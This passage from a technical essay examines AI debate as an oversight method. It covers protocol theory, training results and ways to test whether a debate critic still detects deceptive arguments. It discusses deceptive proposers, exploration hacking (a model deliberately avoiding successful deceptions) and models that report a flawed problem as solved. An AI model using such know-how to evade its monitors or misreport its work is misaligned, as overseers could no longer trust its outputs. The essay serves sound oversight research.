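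Together, the two parts imply that the proposer answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε once training reaches a suitable equilibrium. The proposer may be unable to answer some subclaim on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and its arguments may be unstable on at most the same fraction. The margin η must also be at most ε/ρ^(d+1), and each player's payoff must be less than that amount below its best possible payoff. The exceptions contribute up to 2ε to the probability of error, the margin up to ε, and imperfect play up to 2ε.

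These conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4, three rounds and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy, but each of the first two conditions can fail on at most one question in 25,600. Training must also bring both players to within about 0.00004 of their best payoffs, on a scale where the judge's decision is worth up to 1. The upper bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which exceeds a billion when q is 10. A real estimator might need far less computation, but the theorem doesn't show how much less.

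The proof also doesn't show how training would produce the estimator. It starts with an estimator that considers every combination equally likely and corrects it whenever the proposer could distinguish its probabilities from the truth. Few corrections are needed, so a small enough estimator exists. But each correction uses the true answers, so nobody could run the procedure on questions whose answers are unknown. An earlier preprint's main theorem was also wrong because of how it defined stability, and the 2026 version corrects this.

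### Having to answer each new strategy

The theorem relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader (here, the proposer) commits to a strategy and the follower chooses the best reply to it. Every dishonest strategy has a reply that beats it, but that reply may lose to another dishonest strategy.

Suppose a dishonest proposer always includes one false subclaim out of four and has so far put it in each position equally often. The estimator should then give each subclaim a 75% chance of being true. If the proposer starts putting the false subclaim last every time, the proposer can pick that subclaim, say that 75% is too high and gain 0.75 before weighting. The estimator can stop this by learning the new pattern, but until then the proposer gains from deceiving.

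Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the proposer, so that the proposer always trains against an estimator that responds nearly as well as possible. This should help the estimator detect new deceptions as they appear, but when the proposer is honest, the extra updates would not by themselves keep the estimator in practice at detecting deception.

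In the theory, the follower (the estimator) has a good reply to every strategy the leader (the proposer) could choose. A trained estimator is a single set of weights that can reply well only to the strategies it has already learned to handle, and it needs further training to handle the rest. Whether the guarantee holds in practice depends on how quickly the estimator can learn or relearn replies compared with how quickly the proposer changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose using the proposer's average payoff as a convenient check on whether training has succeeded. The same problem affects this check, because a proposer can also earn a high payoff with false answers if its estimator has become weak.

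### A protocol in which honesty is always the best strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. The protocol handles the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, and the critic's part is simple enough to describe completely.

The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. These answers must imply the claim under the agreed rule, or the proposer loses at once. The critic then calculates how sensitive the argument is to errors. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, the judge checks one small claim, and the proposer wins if its answer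 to that claim was right.

To calculate the sensitivity, the critic gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight of all the subclaims that meets this requirement is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, which equals ρ in the stability condition. In the example of 60 favourable studies out of 90, the critic gives each favourable study a weight of 1/15. Any 15 of them then have a total weight of 1, and all 60 have a total weight of 4.

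When the conclusion is false, a critic that picks subclaims in proportion to their weights has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. In the example, at least 15 of the 60 studies must be wrong, so a random pick finds a wrong one at least a quarter of the time. Over d rounds, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever the proposer does.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the chance of catching a false answer in one debate is only 1 in 64. But an honest proposer never loses, so a developer can repeat the debate and reject the answer after a single loss. About 293 repetitions catch a false answer with 99% probability, and each needs at most one decision from the judge. By comparison, if an argument splits every claim into 90 subclaims at each of three levels, checking all the claims at the bottom would take 729,000 decisions. In general, Li and colleagues show that repetitions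 proportional to ρ^d × log n are enough to catch almost all false answers to questions of length n, where d is the number of rounds.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. When every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different, a checker that is wrong with probability at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d human answers. With the same numbers and an error rate of 1%, it needs at least 63 answers. This bound holds even if an honest critic helps the checker and the checker sees the complete argument. The requirement therefore comes from the argument's sensitivity, and a cleverer choice of subclaims can't remove it.

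This protocol's soundness guarantee is much stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it holds for each question separately, not just on average over questions. The critic has to understand the argument's structure well enough to calculate the weights, but it doesn't have to adapt to the proposer or even know which subclaims are false. When the agreed rule is explicit, an ordinary program could calculate the weights, and it wouldn't lose that ability through lack of practice.

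Detection skill is still useful, because a critic that can see which subclaim is false could point the judge straight to it instead of relying on hundreds of random picks. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use such abilities to get past their limit. Developers might use random picks as a fallback that still catches some false answers after the critic's skill has declined.

One practical obstacle is that arguments in ordinary language rarely come with an agreed rule for combining their subclaims. Another is that the theory assumes the judge never makes a mistake on the final claims. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest proposer would have about a 95% chance of losing at least once in 293 repetitions. The developer would then have to compare how often each answer loses, which takes more repetitions. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be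 easier to learn than Stackelberg equilibria, but they report no training experiment that supports this.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater could still mislead the judge by how it selects and frames true claims, even if the protocol always produced correct verdicts.

### What happened when researchers trained models on it

Guan and Hou trained their models on the prover-estimator variant of debate, using questions about long passages from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test. The proposer and the estimator started as copies of the same Llama model but had separate weights. Two commercial language models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

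They followed the leader-and-follower idea by updating the estimator in every iteration and the proposer only in every fifth. But they trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the judge's answer of 0 or 1, rather than to maximize the protocol's own payoffs. This should have made the estimator's task easier, because it received a direct correction for each subclaim.

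The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, still barely improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for guessing between true and false. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also didn't improve steadily. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% even though it could read the passage.

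Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what reinforcement learning can teach, but their experiment doesn't show that the mismatch is structural. If the subclaims are incoherent, the judge's answers to them are close to noise, and neither player can learn much from them. Guan and Hou themselves list small models, limited computing power, shallow debates and weak supervision of the subclaims among the likely causes. Their proposals for future work include cleaning up the judge's answers and first training the estimator separately, which would make little sense if the incentives were the only problem.

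The training schedule could also explain why the proposer barely changed. It received only about 20 updates in 100 iterations, and a penalty kept it close to the original model. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations, so longer runs required a lot of compute time. The results also don't compare prover-estimator debate with ordinary debate under the same conditions, so it is hard to attribute the proposer's lack of change to this protocol in particular. Kenton and colleagues got a proposer to improve through debate, though with a simpler protocol and a different task.

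The experiment provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments or lost skill, because Guan and Hou didn't test arguments with hidden flaws and their estimator never gained much skill to lose. Their results do show that a developer can't assume models have the basic abilities the theory requires. Before training the two players against each other, it would be sensible to check that the proposer can write relevant subclaims, that the estimator's probabilities are informative, and that the judge gives consistent answers on the final subclaims.

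### When the debaters have to learn what the judge accepts

Debate theory usually assumes that both players already know how the judge will respond to each argument. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, instead study debaters that have to learn this from the judge's successive verdicts. In their model, a mistake is any wrong answer from the proposer, whether or not it wins the debate.

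In one example, the debaters face the same question repeatedly. The proposer chooses between two answers and two arguments. One argument is decisive, so the judge gives the correct answer whatever the critic says. With the other, the judge gives whichever answer the critic names. The proposer keeps any combination that wins and drops any that loses. One time in four, it starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. If the critic then names the proposer's answer, the proposer keeps winning and stays wrong forever. If the critic always names the opposite answer, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

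One common standard is to judge a critic only by its losses in the worst case, where the proposer uses a decisive argument every time. The critic then loses every debate whatever it does, so all strategies are equally good, including agreeing with a wrong answer. Lechner and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's regret instead, which leaves out debates that no critic could have won. They prove that the number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two players' regrets.

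This resembles the free-search game, where an idle critic could earn as much as an attentive one. In this example, however, reinforcement learning gives a critic more incentive to oppose wrong answers than the worst-case standard does, because it rewards the critic for the debates it actually plays. A critic that sometimes opposed the wrong answer would win those debates and learn to do it more often. A trainer also can't easily calculate regret, since that requires knowing which debates were impossible to win.

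Competition can slow learning even when both debaters minimise regret. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which competing debaters may be wrong on half of all questions, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. When debaters cooperate, they can choose their arguments to learn as much as possible from each verdict instead of trying to win. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperative training. But cooperation is a strong assumption when the concern is deception, because a proposer that wants to mislead the judge has no reason to help the critic find the truth.

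Lechner and colleagues' results on unreliable judges, which apply to cooperating debaters, are more worrying. Suppose that, with a perfect judge, the best deterministic learner makes at most D mistakes. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, there are cases in which every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × D. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, k wrong answers add only about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. For D = 10 and k = 100, the learner would make on the order of a hundred mistakes in ordinary online learning, but on the order of a thousand in these cases. Lechner and colleagues also describe a randomised method that makes at most 16 × k × D mistakes on average.

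Debate is more sensitive to wrong verdicts because the debaters never see the correct answer and have to infer it from the judge's verdicts. One wrong verdict can make them discard the right explanation of how the judge decides. These are worst cases, and rare, random mistakes might do much less harm. But debate training rewards a proposer for finding arguments that the judge wrongly accepts, so the judge's mistakes are unlikely to stay random.

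## Testing whether the critic still catches deception

The share of debates that the proposer wins against the current critic is the easiest number to track during debate training, but it is a very poor measure of detection skill. If the judge rejects a proposal exactly when the critic finds a real flaw in it, the proposer wins 60% of debates when half of all proposals are flawed and the critic finds 80% of the flaws. It also wins 60% if both players improve, so that only 40% of proposals are flawed and the critic finds every flaw, or if both get worse, so that 80% are flawed and the critic finds half. The rate can also stay at 60% while the proposer keeps returning to old tricks that the critic has forgotten how to catch.

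A developer therefore needs tests that hold fixed the flawed arguments, the truth about each answer, or one of the players. Before training starts, it should choose the test material, the prompts and how large a decline would count as a failure. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever test makes the critic look good.

### Planted flaws and sound controls

The most direct test gives the critic solutions that never appear in training, some sound and some with a planted flaw. No judge takes part. For each solution, the critic reports either that it is sound or which step is wrong, and the developer checks this against the known position of any planted flaw. The detection rate is the share of planted flaws that the critic locates, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound solutions in which it reports a flaw.

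The test needs the sound solutions because debate rewards a critic for objecting. In a ten-step solution, a critic that always objects to a random step locates one flaw in ten and raises a false alarm on every sound solution. That critic would still score 100% if the developer counted only whether it objected to flawed solutions. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this. After one round of training, their critic caught 86.1% of the wrong steps in PRM800K, up from 74.2%, but accepted only 59.4% of the correct steps, down from 67.8%. Much of the apparent gain in detection may have come from flagging more steps, both right and wrong.

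The best control is a correct solution that differs from the flawed one only in the flaw. For the counting problem about multiples of 4 and 6, the flawed solution would contain the claim that numbers divisible by both are multiples of 24, and the correct one would have 12 instead. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering reasoning, used this design for 120 planted defects. A model got credit only if it flagged the altered step and did not flag the original one. Half of the defects were one-digit slips, and the other half were conceptual, misstating a rule or formula without changing any digit. The four language models tested labelled at most about a third of the conceptual defects as errors.

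Detection varies by type of flaw in medicine too. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) scored language models on how well they told faulty clinical records from fault-free ones, with 0 meaning not at all. They scored between 0.83 and 0.93 on wrong doses, units, codes and patient identifiers, but between 0.45 and 0.74 on missing steps and misused evidence. A single overall rate can hide a change in this pattern. If a critic goes from finding 90% of slips and 50% of conceptual flaws to finding all the slips and 40% of the conceptual flaws, its average on an even mix stays at 70%, but a deceptive proposer could get more conceptual flaws past it.

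Making good planted flaws takes work. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had a language model corrupt correct solutions and report where it had put each error, then checked the results by hand. They kept 95 of the original 187 questions, and in four of those the corrupted solution still reached the right answer. For another set, specialists in biology, chemistry and physics, most of them with doctorates, revised flawed solutions so that they might fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet. Each solution had to argue for a wrong answer and contain a clear first error. These solutions are closer to deception than ordinary mistakes are. But a critic may have seen published test sets before, so a developer would do better to build its own set with the same method and keep it private.

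Using the same solutions at every checkpoint makes a decline easier to detect. Suppose a critic finds 80 of 100 planted flaws early in training and 72 later. If the two tests used different sets of flaws, that gap could well be luck. If they used the same set, the developer can count the flaws that the critic found at one checkpoint but not the other. If the later critic misses 10 flaws that the earlier one found and finds 2 that the earlier one missed, luck would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

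### Critics that notice a flaw and don't report it

A low score doesn't always mean the critic failed to recognise the flaw. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was sound, and the other had a changed value or assumption that made it physically impossible. Each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent Claude models, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5, together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 of them the model then answered a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as solved.

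The form of the reply made a large difference. When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12. However, three of the four models retested solved fewer of the sound problems with the new form, and Opus 4.8 dropped from 24 to 19. These rates can't be applied to a debate critic, because the flaws were in the questions and not in another model's solution, but a critic's score could easily depend on the form of the reply in the same way.

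This suggests running the planted-flaw test twice, once with the prompt from debate training and once with a neutral prompt that asks for any flaw and allows the answer "none". If detection drops only under the debate prompt, the critic has probably kept its skill but stopped using it. If detection drops under both, the skill has probably declined. A developer can also check whether the critic's private reasoning mentions the planted flaw. *ProReviewer* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on 115 research papers with one planted error each, found that its own system sometimes recorded an error in its working log but left it out of the final review. The system's detection rate was the highest of those tested, at only 27%.

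Each test also needs several runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 when Yang and Wang repeated the test about a day later with the same prompts. They could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or its results vary that much. Opus 5 led the older Opus 4.8 by 23 to 7 in the first comparison, but by only 12 to 9 on the retest. Developers who test their own checkpoints know that the weights have not changed, but a single run could still mislead them about whether a critic has declined.

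### Real errors are harder to find than planted ones

Planted flaws tend to make a critic look better than it is. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. The system withheld 70% to 90% of answers with the kinds of planted error that needed a language model to spot, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself. That isn't much higher than the share of unaltered correct answers it withheld, which was between a third and two-fifths.

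*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests critics on errors that models made themselves, because planted errors may not resemble these. Three leading models of the time wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, and mathematical experts marked all 1,860 steps. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of sound solutions a model accepts and the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies the first wrong step, so it is low if either share is low. GPT-5 scored highest, with 69.7. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised step checker, scored 37.3, though it had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, the older set that Chen and colleagues used. The weaker models failed mostly by marking nearly every step as correct.

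*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses newer models and a stricter test. Experts judged 888 proofs that language models had written for university-level problems and located the errors in them. Another language model then checked whether the tested model's explanation matched the experts' analysis. The checking model's scores agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
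|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. A test that recorded only verdicts would count these as successes. They would be less useful in a debate, because a judge checking the critic's claim would find no flaw where the critic pointed.

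The models in the table would probably score higher on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which another model's repeated checks had disagreed. The table doesn't include the newest models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both rejected all 30 impossible problems in Yang and Wang's first test, so they may do better here too.

The results give limited support to the hope that a critic which shares weights with the proposer will remain able to find errors because the proposer keeps learning mathematics. On the 31 hardest problems that appeared in both parts of the benchmark, models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models. But only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, as the cause of failure, while 25 of the 112 invalid proofs it wrongly accepted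 had such errors. A developer therefore can't assume that a model which no longer makes a certain mistake will notice it in someone else's work.

A sensible test set would therefore mix planted flaws, errors the proposer made on its own, and deceptive arguments written by experts, with each type scored separately. But none of these was optimised to get past this particular critic, as a deceptive proposer's arguments would be.

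### Whether the judge's verdicts track the truth

A critic can pass every planted-flaw test and still fail to stop false answers if the judge ignores it. To check this, the developer compares the judge's verdicts with the truth on problems whose answers are known. Let TP be the number of correct proposals that the judge accepts, TN the flawed proposals it rejects, FP the flawed proposals it accepts and FN the correct proposals it rejects. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is

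MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Kenton and colleagues treated a falling MCC as the sign that a debater was exploiting the judge. They preferred it to accuracy because accuracy depends heavily on how many proposals are correct. If 70 of 100 proposals are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate, even though it gives correct and incorrect proposals the same verdict.

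Here are three judges that each see 70 correct and 30 flawed proposals.

| | Correct proposals accepted | Flawed proposals rejected | Correct proposals wrongly rejected | Flawed proposals wrongly accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 21 | 7 (10%) | 9 (30%) | 0.61 |
| Judge B | 68 | 6 | 2 (3%) | 24 (80%) | 0.29 |
| Judge C | 20 | 29 | 50 (71%) | 1 (3%) | 0.28 |

For judge A, the numerator is 63 × 21 − 9 × 7 = 1,260 and the denominator is √(72 × 70 × 30 × 28), or about 2,058, which gives 0.61. Judges B and C have nearly the same MCC but opposite problems. Judge B accepts most flawed proposals, which could happen if the critic had stopped finding flaws or the proposer had learned to persuade the judge to overlook them. Judge C rejects most correct proposals, which could happen if the critic had learned to win with spurious critiques. More practice at detection might help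 with judge B but would do little for judge C, so the developer has to report both error rates alongside the MCC.

The MCC can also change while the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose judge A keeps its error rates of 10% and 30% while the proposer improves until only 2% of its proposals are flawed. Out of 1,000 proposals, the judge then accepts 882 of the 980 correct ones and rejects 14 of the 20 flawed ones, and its MCC drops from 0.61 to 0.27. A developer watching the MCC during training might conclude that the judge was being fooled. To avoid this, the developer can calculate the MCC on a fixed set of proposals as well as on current ones.

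The MCC alone can't show whether the critic or the judge caused a failure. One way to find out is to have the judge rule on the same proposals with and without the critique. If the critic finds the flaws in the planted-flaw test but its critiques don't improve the judge's verdicts, either the critic argues unpersuasively or the judge is at fault. If the verdicts hold steady while the critic detects fewer flaws, the critic is getting worse in a way that debates against the current proposer don't reveal.

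### Matching players from different points in training

Cross-play can uncover that kind of forgetting. The developer saves checkpoints during training and matches each proposer against critics from other points in the run. The table below gives invented win rates for the proposer in each pairing.

| | First critic | Second critic | Third critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposer | 50% | 20% | 45% |
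| Second proposer | 75% | 50% | 35% |
| Third proposer | 60% | 65% | 50% |

Self-play produces only the diagonal, where the proposer always wins 50%. The top row shows the first proposer's win rate against each critic. It falls from 50% to 20% against the second critic, which learned to beat that proposer, then rises to 45% against the third, which lost most of that ability. This fall and rise indicates forgetting. If the critics had kept what they learned, the win rate would have stayed near 20% or fallen further. A rise from the start would suggest that the critics were getting steadily worse.

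Chen and colleagues measured part of such a table. Against their original critic, three successive versions of the generator that plants errors won 20.6%, 32.5% and 30.3% of the time, so the last version was no better against that critic than the one before it. But they don't report matches between these generators and the critic whose accuracy had dropped to 72.0%, which could have shown whether that critic had forgotten how to catch older errors.

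A gradual decline in the critic is hard to detect when the checkpoints being compared are close together. Kenton and colleagues, who saw no clear cycling, paired players only 5% of the training run apart. If a critic's win rate against a fixed proposer fell steadily by 25 percentage points over half of the run, it would fall only 2.5 points in each 5% step. With 400 debates per pairing, random variation in a win rate near 50% is about that large. Matches against much older opponents would show the full 25-point drop.

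A full table for ten checkpoints needs 100 pairings, or 40,000 debates at 400 per pairing. If the proposer speaks only once, the developer can save money by storing proposals from a few early checkpoints and running only the newer critics on them. Stored proposals also remove one source of noise, because every critic responds to the same arguments.

The judge still decides who wins, so a critic may do better in cross-play just because it is better at convincing the judge of flaws that don't exist. To distinguish this from better detection, the developer can report results for correct and flawed proposals separately and check whether the critic located the flaw. If a later critic wins more debates against correct proposals, it has become better at misleading the judge. A larger limitation is that cross-play covers only strategies that some checkpoint has used. If the proposer was honest throughout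 training, cross-play tests the critic only against honest mistakes.

### Training a fresh opponent to deceive the critic

To find out what a deceptive proposer could do, the developer has to train one. The developer freezes the critic and trains a new proposer against it, rewarding wrong answers in which the critic finds no flaw. This estimates the critic's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent could earn against the critic than an opponent earns in equilibrium.

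In the inspection game with costly searches, for instance, the proposer earns 0 in equilibrium. If the critic searches only 10% of proposals, a proposer that always deceives earns 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6, so the critic's exploitability is 0.6. A proposer that deceives only 1% of the time during training earns an average of 0.006 against the same critic, so ordinary training results would show about a hundredth of the critic's exploitability.

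The opponent should be a new proposer, because the current one may have lost its skill at deception. It could start from a model saved before debate training, or from one that has already learned to write deceptive arguments. Its reward has to depend on the true answer, or it could do well just by being right. Chen and colleagues saw how much this matters when they trained a generator without penalising it for changes that did no real damage. Only 12.1% of its altered steps made another model fail the problem, compared with 33.6% for their best generator.

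Running the same attack on frozen critics from several checkpoints shows whether training has made the critic easier to exploit. If a new proposer needs 2,000 updates to get one false answer in five past an early critic but only 300 to do so with a late one, the late critic is easier to exploit, even if the two score similarly on planted flaws. A successful attack on a single critic is weaker evidence, because a frozen critic can't adapt and an attacker with enough training will probably find some weakness in any critic. Attacking a frozen critic is a realistic test if developers will deploy it without further training, but it is harsher than debate training, where the critic can respond.

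A failed attack is only weak evidence that the critic still catches deception, because the new proposer's reward is only a lower bound on what the best proposer could get. The new proposer could fall short for several ordinary reasons. If the critic almost always catches it, it has few successes to learn from. Its safety training may also have taught it to avoid deceiving people. In the worst case, it may be exploration hacking, deliberately avoiding successful deceptions so that training doesn't reinforce them. If 3,000 attempts all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that this proposer succeeds less than 0.1% of the time, but another proposer might succeed often. To draw a broader conclusion, the developer would need some guarantee that training had explored the possible arguments thoroughly.

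The developer can at least check that its attack can find a known weakness. It could train a copy of the critic to ignore one kind of flaw, such as errors in units, and run the same attack on that copy without telling the attacker about the weakness. If the attack doesn't find it, then the attack's failure against the real critic is no reason to trust that critic. A failure would be somewhat more informative if the developer started several attacks from different models and gave some of them examples of the flaws that the critic missed in the planted-flaw test.

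The reverse test freezes the proposer and trains a new critic against it, rewarding the critic for locating real flaws. The debate-trained critic is worse than it could be if it misses many flaws that the new critic finds in the same proposals. If the new critic also fails to find flaws, they may be impossible to find in practice, as in an obfuscated argument, or the new critic may have been trained too briefly. Kenton and colleagues ran a similar side experiment in which they trained only the critic, but they did not compare that critic with the debate-trained one on the same solutions.

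A variation of the reverse test could help show whether the critic has lost the skill or only stopped using it. The developer gives the debate-trained critic and a copy of the model from before debate training the same short training in finding planted flaws. If the critic starts out worse but catches up within a few updates, it probably still had most of the skill. If it learns no faster than the older model and stays behind, debate training has done more lasting damage, which brief retraining before deployment is unlikely to repair.

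## Keeping deceptive arguments in the training mix

If a critic loses practice because deceptive arguments have become rare, the developer can add some to the training mix. The developer then has to decide how many the critic needs and where to get them, and make sure that producing them doesn't teach a model to deceive. Researchers have tried several sources, but only one of the experiments in this section trained models in debate. The others trained models to check mathematics or refuse harmful requests, so applying their results to debate is an inference.

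### How many deceptive arguments a critic needs

Let s be the share of deceptive arguments in which the critic locates the flaw, and p the share of deceptive proposals among those it meets in training. As an illustration, suppose each round of training changes the critic's skill from s to

s + 0.5p(1 − s) − 0.02s.

The middle term is the skill the critic gains from practice, which is larger when deceptive proposals are common and when the critic still has a lot to learn. The last term is the skill it forgets, which is 2% per round. The rates for practice and forgetting are both invented.

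With no deceptive proposals, skill falls from 0.80 to 0.25 in about 58 rounds. In the inspection game, a critic below 0.25 could not deter deception even by searching every proposal. With a fixed quota of deceptive proposals, skill settles where practice and forgetting cancel out:

s = 0.5p / (0.5p + 0.02) = p / (p + 0.04).

| Share of deceptive proposals | Skill settles at |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 |
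| 1.3% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.71 |
| 16% | 0.80 |
| 36% | 0.90 |

Under this rule, a quota of 1.3% is enough to keep deception unprofitable, but preserving the original skill of 0.80 requires a quota of 16%. The smaller quota is risky because it depends on the payoffs of an invented game and leaves no margin for error.

The quota a critic needs depends on how fast it forgets compared with how fast it learns. If it forgets twice as fast but learns at the same rate, it needs twice the quota. A developer could estimate both rates by training one copy of the critic without deceptive proposals and another with a known share of them, and giving both copies the planted-flaw test every few rounds.

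A quota that seems generous can still be too small if it is split among many kinds of deception. Suppose 10% of proposals are deceptive, spread evenly over ten kinds, and practice on one kind doesn't help with the others. Each kind then makes up only 1% of proposals, and the critic's skill at each settles at 0.20. This is a worst case, since some practice probably carries over, but it is a good reason to set quotas by type of flaw.

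Occasional deceptive rounds preserve the critic's skill at detecting deception only if they come well before it has lost most of that skill. If every tenth round is entirely deceptive and the rest contain no deception, skill moves between about 0.70 and 0.83. If only every hundredth round is deceptive, skill drops to 0.07 before each deceptive round.

### Assigning a debater the false side

The most direct way to guarantee false arguments in training is to make a debater defend a false answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, one of the two debaters always had to defend a tempting wrong answer, so the model argued for a falsehood half the time.

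The debaters were copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which Arnesen and colleagues had fine-tuned on human verdicts. Each time the debater being trained had a turn, the program sampled two speeches for its side and played out the debate after each. It then trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in that side.

After two iterations, the model won 67% of its debates against an average checkpoint, up from 31% before this training. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The training never used the correct answers as a reward.

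However, better detection of flaws probably explains little of the gain. Averaged over all checkpoints, the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading speeches by two advocates who had never seen each other's arguments. The judge was also as accurate after debates with one speech per side, which allowed no replies, as after debates with two. The use of evidence did change, with the fully trained model quoting nearly twice as many words from the story. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation did not yet seem to affect the judge's decisions.

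A critic can face a false argument in every debate and still get little practice at finding flaws if the judge doesn't reward it for finding them. When sides are assigned, a debater also has to attack the opposing answer whether or not it is wrong, so nothing rewards it for recognising a sound argument, which is part of detecting deception.

A developer could assign answers less often in the standard game, for example by giving the proposer a false answer to defend in 5% of debates without telling the critic which ones. Prompting the proposer to be wrong would not be enough, because training soon removed that behavior in the runs by Kenton and colleagues. The developer would have to fix the answer in advance and discard any proposal that did not defend it.

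### Training a separate model to plant flaws

Another model can write the deceptive arguments instead of the proposer. Chen and colleagues' "sneaky generator" did this for single steps of mathematical solutions. Both the generator and its critic started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before they played against each other, the generator was trained on 13,000 examples of correct steps turned into wrong ones through faulty logic, a miscalculation, a misread condition, a misused rule or a wrong approach. The critic was trained on about 21,800 short critiques whose verdicts agreed with human labels.

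In each game, the winner earned +1 and the loser −1. The generator could lose either because the critic caught the error or because the altered step did no real damage to the solution. Its training data contained equal numbers of successful deceptions and each of these two kinds of failure.

The critic wrote four critiques of each altered step. When some were right and others wrong, Chen and colleagues paired a right critique with a wrong one, reinforcing the former and discouraging the latter. This taught the critic to tell good verdicts from bad ones on the same step. After one round of training with these pairs, its accuracy on ProcessBench was 76.8%, compared with 75.0% without them.

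The table shows the critic's results on errors that people had marked in solutions written by other models.

| | Before the game | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average accuracy | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K, correct steps accepted | 67.8% | 59.4% | 74.8% |
| PRM800K, wrong steps caught | 74.2% | 86.1% | 76.9% |
| DeltaBench, correct steps accepted | 45.9% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
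| DeltaBench, wrong steps caught | 64.0% | 49.3% | 52.8% |

The first round made the critic more likely to flag steps as wrong on PRM800K and less likely to on DeltaBench. The second round made its judgments more balanced on PRM800K but helped little on DeltaBench. The second round's 0.9-point gain on ProcessBench, which had 3,400 test steps, could be due to chance. Still, the final critic beat DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had drafted its first training examples, on all three sets.

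The critic also helped other models. Chen and colleagues had it check each solution as another model wrote it, and that model had to redo any step the critic rejected. With a majority vote over five attempts, this raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score from 82.0% to 85.2% on 500 competition problems. On AIME 2024, a harder contest, the score rose from 16.7% to 23.3%, but that is only two more problems out of 30.

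In the failed version of round two, the critic got worse after playing a generator that rarely fooled it. The critic's training data also included the games from round one, so keeping old examples did not prevent the decline.

One possible explanation is that half of the critic's training examples had to be wrong verdicts. If the generator rarely fools the critic, many of these may come from a few unusual steps, which the critic may memorise. A developer could instead have the generator write several versions of each flaw and keep one that fools the critic. At the generator's success rate of 13.2%, eight independent attempts would include at least one success 68% of the time. Real attempts at the same step would tend to succeed or fail together, so the actual rate would be lower.

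### When the flaws are too hard to learn from

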